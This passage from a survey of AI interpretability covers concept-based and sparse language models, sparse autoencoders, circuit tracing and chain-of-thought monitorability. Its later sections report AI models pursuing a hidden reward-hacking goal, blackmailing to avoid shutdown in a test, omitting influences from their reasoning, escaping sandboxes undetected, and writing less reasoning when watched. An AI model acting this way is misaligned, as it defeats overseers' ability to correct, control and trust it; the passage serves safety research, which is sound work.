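If Rudin is right, interpretable models should be nearly as accurate as unconstrained ones on noisy tables of records about people, such as loan applications. A bank can check this for its own data by training both kinds of model and testing them on loans left out of the training data. For images, *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that networks designed to reason from example cases were as accurate as unconstrained ones.

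Interpretable models are much harder to build for language. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to build language models that are interpretable by design, in the strict sense of having explicit logic that a person can understand. Two recent projects have tried to make at least part of a language model readable.

### Guide Labs' concept-based model

In February 2026, Guide Labs released a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The company describes it as the first language model that can trace any text it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). It generates text by filling in blanks, in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).

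The company first needed a list of concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had a language model tag 44 million short passages, merged the tags into about 33,000 named concepts, and used a smaller model to label the training text. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

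The model resembles a concept bottleneck, with an ordinary network in front. Just before the output, it splits the network's activation h into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of named concepts. The second, û, is a weighted sum of about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is the remainder. Because the final step is linear, the score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once, so the list is short enough to inspect.

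This exactness is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the residual is defined as the difference between h and the two concept sums. The three parts would therefore add up to h even if the concepts were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues randomly removed the residual during training so that the model would learn to rely on the concepts. They report that the concepts account for 88 per cent of the contributions to the output, but this figure includes both named and unnamed concepts.

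Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies some of the unnamed concepts, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. After training, somebody has to work out what these concepts mean, as with a black box.

The loss in performance is hard to isolate. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models with and without the concept module and found a small penalty that stayed constant as the models grew. They compared their 8-billion-parameter model with other companies' models, which differ in many other ways. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) summarizes the same work and adds the approximate training compute.

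| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score, base model (%) | Average score after instruction training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The two averages come from different sets of tests. Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive for its compute, and the base version beats two models that used about twice as much. But LLaDA, which also generates text by filling in blanks, scores ten points higher with a similar amount of compute, and after instruction training the gap is 21 points. The models it is compared with are all small and far behind the best systems of 2026.

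### Clarity and tests of steering

Guide Labs opened its Clarity platform to invited users on 3 June 2026. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) describe a chatbot with an extra panel. When a user clicks on part of an answer, the panel shows the concepts that contributed to that part and the most similar passages in the training data. The answer did not necessarily come from those passages, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim a causal link.

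At its launch, Clarity did not show which parts of the prompt mattered. Madsen and colleagues calculate this with integrated gradients, using the model's blank marker as the baseline. The marker is a better-founded baseline than an arbitrary zero because the model learned during training to treat it as missing information. However, the method's intermediate steps blend the marker with a real word, and the model was not trained on such blends.

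Users can also amplify or suppress a concept, which researchers call steering. In Plant and Guo's example, the chatbot describes a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral. They conclude that a company could be more confident using the chatbot to support hiring. One reworded description is weak evidence for this conclusion, since a model can avoid gendered words and still favour men when it ranks candidates.

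An outside test gave worse results. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked the model to spot urgent medical problems in written cases. It caught 47 of the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor. The researchers then changed the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. The best of their main settings, which oddly switched the hazard concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct answers. Changing randomly chosen concepts worked about as well.

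Basu and colleagues also tested edits within the range of values the model normally produces, which corrected 19 misses but lost 24 correct answers. Guide Labs could otherwise reply that edits are reliable only within that range. The February release was a base model without instruction training, which may explain why it missed so many hazards but doesn't explain why the relevant concepts worked no better than random ones.

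### Hidden information and partial readability

A named concept can carry information that its name doesn't indicate, which researchers call concept leakage. In the bank's concept bottleneck, training might push the score for "irregular income" slightly higher for applicants from a poor postcode, because this improves the predictions. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The explanation would correctly show how much the "sports" concept contributed to a prediction, but a reader wouldn't realise that some of that contribution came from gender.

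Their main defence is to replace the model's own concept scores with the correct labels during much of training, so that extra information hidden in the scores can't improve its output. They phased this out in the last stage of base training, because no labels are available when people use the model. They also used training penalties to keep the scores close to the labels and discourage overlap between named and unnamed concepts. After instruction training, though, their measure of overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9. None of their four measures directly tests whether a named concept contains a hidden one.

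A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the related objection that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The best evidence against this is in the February announcement. Guide Labs removed the residual and found only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the concepts must contain most of what the model needs for those tasks. Yet when Madsen and colleagues compared versions built with and without a residual, omitting it reduced capability enough that they kept it.

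Even without leakage, the concepts would explain only the last step. A user can see that "wildlife" contributed to a sentence but not how the network decided that "wildlife" was relevant. The concept module holds about 4 per cent of the parameters, and the rest of the network remains a black box. Madsen and colleagues answer that they promise only a "targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", not an account of every part, and in its summary the company calls it "not a fully transparent model".

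### Networks with very few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the inside of the network readable as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights (the strengths of the connections between parts) in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

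They then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected parts, that could do the task while every other part stayed fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

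The researchers spent about a day working through each of three circuits by hand. The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same mistake in similarly capable ordinary networks. Correctly predicting an unfamiliar mistake is much stronger evidence that a description is faithful to the model than the description merely sounding right.

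*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks.

Sparse models need far more extra computing power than Guide Labs' model does. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Small circuits also don't make the whole network readable. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some units still take part in several unrelated tasks.

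Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They propose training sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, so that researchers can learn which patterns to look for in ordinary networks. They also suggest linking a sparse model to an existing one and studying only a narrow behaviour, such as deception. In early trials of such links, changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

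## How far can a language model be taken apart into understandable pieces?

Networks with very few connections, such as those of Gao and colleagues, take too much computing power to replace ordinary language models, so most researchers look for readable parts in networks that are already trained. Neurons, the units that produce the individual numbers in an activation, are the obvious candidates, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this mismatch between neurons and meaningful concepts as a major obstacle to understanding language models.

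### Superposition

The leading explanation for the mismatch is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to record whether a text is in French, whether it concerns law and whether it contains a quotation. The network can give each of these three features its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. French is (1, 0), law is (−0.5, 0.87) and quotation is (−0.5, −0.87).

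When several features are present, their directions add together in the activation. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of that feature's direction and summing the results.

| Text | Activation | French | Law | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

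Networks commonly set negative numbers to zero. For the first text, this gives exactly the right answer. For the second, it correctly removes "quotation", but the other two features come out at only half their true strength. When all three features are present, their directions cancel and the layer's values are all zero.

The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in one text in 100, a French text has about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one of the other two. Real layers have thousands of neurons and so have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, which means any two features interfere far less than in this example.

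The second neuron in this example shows why single neurons are hard to read. It is positive for law and negative for quotations, and it is zero for a French text, a legal text with a quotation, and a text with none of the three features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations without knowing beforehand what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form:

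$$z=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns the activation x into z, which holds a strength for every feature on the list. The function σ keeps the strengths above a learned threshold and sets the others to zero. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The b terms are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

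$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

The first term measures the approximation's error. The second is λ times the number of active features. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and the result would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so.

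The difference x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the features leave unexplained. Suppose an autoencoder has learned exactly the right three directions in the two-neuron example. It rebuilds the activation for the French text perfectly, but for the French legal text it finds strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 and rebuilds only half the activation. This error comes entirely from the wrong strengths. In a real network, the difference could also come from features the autoencoder hasn't learned, or from information that isn't stored as a sum of directions, and the size of the difference doesn't show which.

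A small remainder can also be misleading. If the autoencoder added a fourth feature, "French legal text", pointing along (0.5, 0.87), it would rebuild that activation perfectly with one active feature instead of two. Both terms of the loss would fall, even though the network itself stores French and law separately.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this kind of problem can be by testing autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Researchers should therefore treat a feature as a hypothesis about the network until they have tested what it does.

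### Circuit tracing

A list of features describes the information a layer represents, but the output depends on what later layers do with that information. Ameisen and colleagues' circuit tracing method follows this process for one prompt at a time.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

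$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here ŷ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ, and a holds the strengths of the features that read from layer ℓ′.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 are active on each token, and the reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. A transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5 per cent. When the features replaced every MLP in that smaller model, its most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The researchers left out prompts that were easy for the model or that it answered wrongly.

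To study one prompt more exactly, they add the missing part of each MLP's output back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine the earlier positions each token draws on, at their values from the original run. The replacement's output then exactly matches the original model's. As with the residual in Guide Labs' model, this match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful.

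The next step is to draw a graph of influences. With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of feature s on a later feature t is simply

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the strength of s on this prompt and w is the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.4, it contributes 0.8. Adding up all such contributions gives the input to "say Austin", which becomes active if the total passes its threshold.

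Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The software keeps the features and connections that most influence the output, and researchers group similar features by hand. The resulting graph is readable but incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues score completeness by how much of the important influence comes from features in the graph rather than from errors and discarded parts. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70 and one with 27 scored 0.58.

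The graph still describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it on the original. They suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model's activations, let the later layers run and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### What the graphs revealed

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked it out by first identifying Texas. The resulting graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

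When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because the swap should not have produced California's capital if the model relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

A second study tested whether the model plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the new line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a word they chose at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because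 the model doesn't always plan.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained two main routes. One computed an approximate total, near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91.

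The model also uses many of the same features in different languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it activated 20 of 27 features from the shared part of the circuit in all three cases. When researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. They had to set the "synonym" features to six times their normal strength, so the test is better evidence of what these features can do than of what they do in ordinary use.

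In a medical example, the model read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, headache and nausea, and had to suggest what to ask her next. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion became asking about decreased appetite, a sign of a bile system disorder, which was the main alternative diagnosis. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the connections in the graph mirror the real relations between the disease and its symptoms, but notes that the graph only approximates the model.

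Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that another team had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short chats tested, but in only one when the researchers removed the chat format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers knew about the goal beforehand, so the result doesn't show that they would have discovered it.

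### How much the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Attention accounts for some of the gap. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why. In the opposites example, an important link between the "opposite" and "large" features ran through the attention patterns, so the method could not trace it.

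The replacement model can also reach its answer through different steps from the original. In a question about capitals, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of length seven made up only of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version moved them all into the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a "Denmark" feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. It is shorter and easier to read, but they acknowledge that it is unfaithful to the extent that the same interaction takes place in the original model.

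Lindsey and colleagues measured how far the replacement model departs from the original by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a short step than for a long chain. Some of the agreement is automatic because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so they give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

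### Features that look alike

A feature's name can also be wrong or too vague. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active when a model answers that grass is green. They respond to similar texts and promote similar words, but suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other doesn't change it.

The features differ in which later features they activate. The ineffective feature activates features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as those on web pages. When the researchers asked the model for green's code, suppressing this feature did change the answer to blue's code.

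They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Each group had only one feature that affected the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked that feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature most, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score modestly, to 0.355.

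One application used a test in which an AI assistant could resort to blackmail to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on that desperation. Amplifying that feature led the model to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary, but predicting which feature will change behaviour is a stricter check than giving a feature a plausible label.

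### Comparisons with simpler methods

Successful examples don't show whether sparse autoencoders work better than methods that need less compute. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe at detecting prompts in which a user wants help to cause harm. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which they trained on the model's activations with labelled examples.

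The researchers expected the autoencoder to have the advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn patterns that occur by chance in the training data. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with known tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different tricks. The test also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters.

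On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes limited to one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

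Another test shows that the unexplained remainder matters. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. The probe's score fell by 0.0009 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, because the autoencoder had discarded information that was useful for unfamiliar prompts but hardly needed for the training ones.

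They list several possible reasons for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, the autoencoder may lack the right features, or its features may represent accidental patterns as well as they represent relevant ones. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This was part of a wider change that the team's leader, Neel Nanda, describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

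*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that tested steering as well as detection, using 500 concepts from the published feature labels for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, each method had to make the model include a concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

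| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the new method of Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
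| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the autoencoder at both detection and steering. Counting words also detected concepts much better than an autoencoder feature chosen by its label. Choosing the feature with labelled examples fixed most of the detection problem but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection and poor at steering, so a direction that detects a concept won't necessarily work for steering.

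Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels explain part of the autoencoder's weakness. Jørgensen and Hansen followed up in 2026 by labelling features with the topic tags that users gave posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. With these labels, steering on several forums worked about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting.

The comparison is not quite equal, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. They have shown that some features control what their labels describe, which matters for interpretation, but an engineer who needs to steer a particular concept may find that no feature matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful in research than in commercial products.

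### What sparse autoencoders are still good for

A probe can find only what it was trained to find. If the bank's engineer suspects that the network uses ethnicity, she can train a probe for it. She would be less likely to train one for a code that a single branch enters differently, because she doesn't know about the problem. A sparse autoencoder lists features without needing a target, so she could look through the most active ones and notice one that responds only to that branch.

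Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. Removing such differences before the final comparison also helped the linear probe, so their results may understate the autoencoder's practical value.

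In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods, such as reading the texts that score highest on an ordinary probe, could reveal accidental patterns and bad data about as well as sparse autoencoders. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers report that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared when they searched hard for a strong competing method.

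Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders in safety work. According to the June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates*, researchers typically start from a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the important active features, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then monitor other conversations for the same features. Finding the important features is hard because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern only grammar or particular words.

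The June issue proposes averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before applying the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But they were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74 per cent correct compared with 95 per cent for ordinary features, because ordinary features often preserve specific words.

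### Technical obstacles since 2025

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many other groups. It divides the work into three steps: taking the network apart, describing what the parts do and testing the descriptions. Progress since then has been uneven.

The first step, splitting the model into parts, remains the least settled. Neurons and whole attention components are poor units because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. Sparse autoencoders also have flaws, including feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "missed payment" feature might stay inactive for credit cards because a separate "missed card payment" feature can represent both the missed payment and the card, which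 avoids the training penalty for activating a second feature. An engineer who relied on the general feature would overlook those cases.

Smith and colleagues report that a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduces absorption substantially. They are less sure that a network contains one true set of concepts. The low recovery rates that Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 suggest that better designs haven't solved the basic problem. Some information may also need a different kind of description. An October 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found geometric structure behind a model's performance on a counting task, and a list of separate features could easily obscure that structure.

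Describing the parts is now faster, but still not reliable. Researchers grouped the features in the 2025 graphs by hand. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates much of this work by testing how each feature responds to varied prompts and grouping features that behave alike. On two circuits for naming capitals, its simplified graphs had an average completeness of 0.83. Both circuits are variants of an example that people had already explained, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do on an unfamiliar circuit.

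More people can now test the descriptions. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports on shared software and free transcoders for small open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a library for training new transcoders. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the shared software to study how models handle several languages. Its graphs keep the features responsible for 80 per cent of the effect on the output, so a different threshold would give a larger or smaller circuit.

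Even with easier access, the graphs can be checked against a right answer only where researchers have already worked out a circuit by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses one such case, in which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, is given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons in this model that suppress years before the start of the war and promote later ones.

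Goodfire's transcoder matched the model's next token 59 per cent of the time, and some of its features were relevant, including some that respond just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire could not say why. The transcoder may divide the same calculation into different pieces, or it may describe a calculation that GPT-2 doesn't perform.

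## Can a model's thinking be read in plain language?

When asked how it reached an answer, a language model can give a plausible explanation that is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match the computation the model used. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph of its internal features instead contained one route that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit.

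Researchers read the steps that a model writes out before it answers, or they use a separate tool to translate its activations into words.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Developers call the reasoning a model writes out a chain of thought. AI Digest's *What’s your AI thinking?* traces it to 2022, when researchers at Google Brain found that prompting models to reason step by step raised their performance on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic reasoning tasks by 6 to 90 per cent. The written steps therefore help produce the answer, but they could still leave out something that decided it.

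*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model answers B. The researchers ask again, adding a remark that an expert favours C. If the answer changes to C, the remark very probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. If a bank used a model like these to assess loans, a branch manager's remark in the file could change a decision without appearing in the written reasons.

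Copying an answer from a hint takes almost no reasoning, though, so the model doesn't need to write anything down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a long calculation does require writing. A network has a fixed number of layers, and information passes through them in one direction for each token. If a network has 60 layers and each performs one step, it can't finish 200 successive steps before producing the next token. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a person can read them too.

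### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought can reveal a bad plan even if it leaves out some of what influenced the model. If a model that is supposed to repair a program writes "I could just delete the failing test", a monitor can stop it. AI Digest reports that some researchers now consider this enough and no longer ask for complete faithfulness. They call the weaker property monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

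*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test for monitorability. Like the hint experiment, an intervention test changes something in the prompt. It then checks whether a monitor can detect the effect. The second kind checks whether a monitor can tell how the model solved a task, and the third whether it can tell if the result has a particular property, such as being harmful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and final outputs.

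Monitoring also depends on models being unable to change their reasoning on instruction. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* tested this by setting rules for the reasoning, such as working through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in its chain of thought only 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent in its final answers. A model that has this much trouble avoiding a word would probably also find it hard to keep a plan out of its reasoning. OpenAI welcomed the result in an account titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

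### Newer models need less written reasoning

Both of these protections weakened during 2026. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI said that this was not intentional and disputed a press report that a new performance technique might have made the model less transparent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected monitoring to keep getting harder. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he also co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

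In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might deteriorate. By December the institute had test results, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gives the figures.

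The researchers asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Earlier models solved problems rated at up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes. These ratings are rough estimates of difficulty, but the increase is too large for the imprecision to matter much. Much more reasoning can now take place in the activations, where a monitor that reads only text can't detect it.

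Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they rarely managed it over tens of thousands of words. They were explicitly told to leave it out, so the test doesn't show how often they omit things in ordinary use.

A third experiment tested a monitor that could see the models' actions but not their chain of thought. The models tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16 per cent of all its runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every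 escape that required the most complicated actions.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a monitor. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote during one test that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. However, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their written reasoning remained transparent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring by a second AI model, which reads an agent's actions and reasoning, as a core safeguard.

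OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict ordinary text better also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain architectural changes. It also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, can increase the model's control over what it writes. The earlier test with forbidden words found that more reinforcement learning reduced this control. Both results could be right if the effect depends on the tasks and rewards, but developers can't assume that further training will keep the reasoning readable. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, but still expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

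### Experiments on introspection

If a model does more of its reasoning in its activations, it would help if the model could report what they contain. A hint experiment can't settle whether a model can do this, because a model that doesn't mention a hint might be unable to report the hint's influence, or might be able to but not do it.

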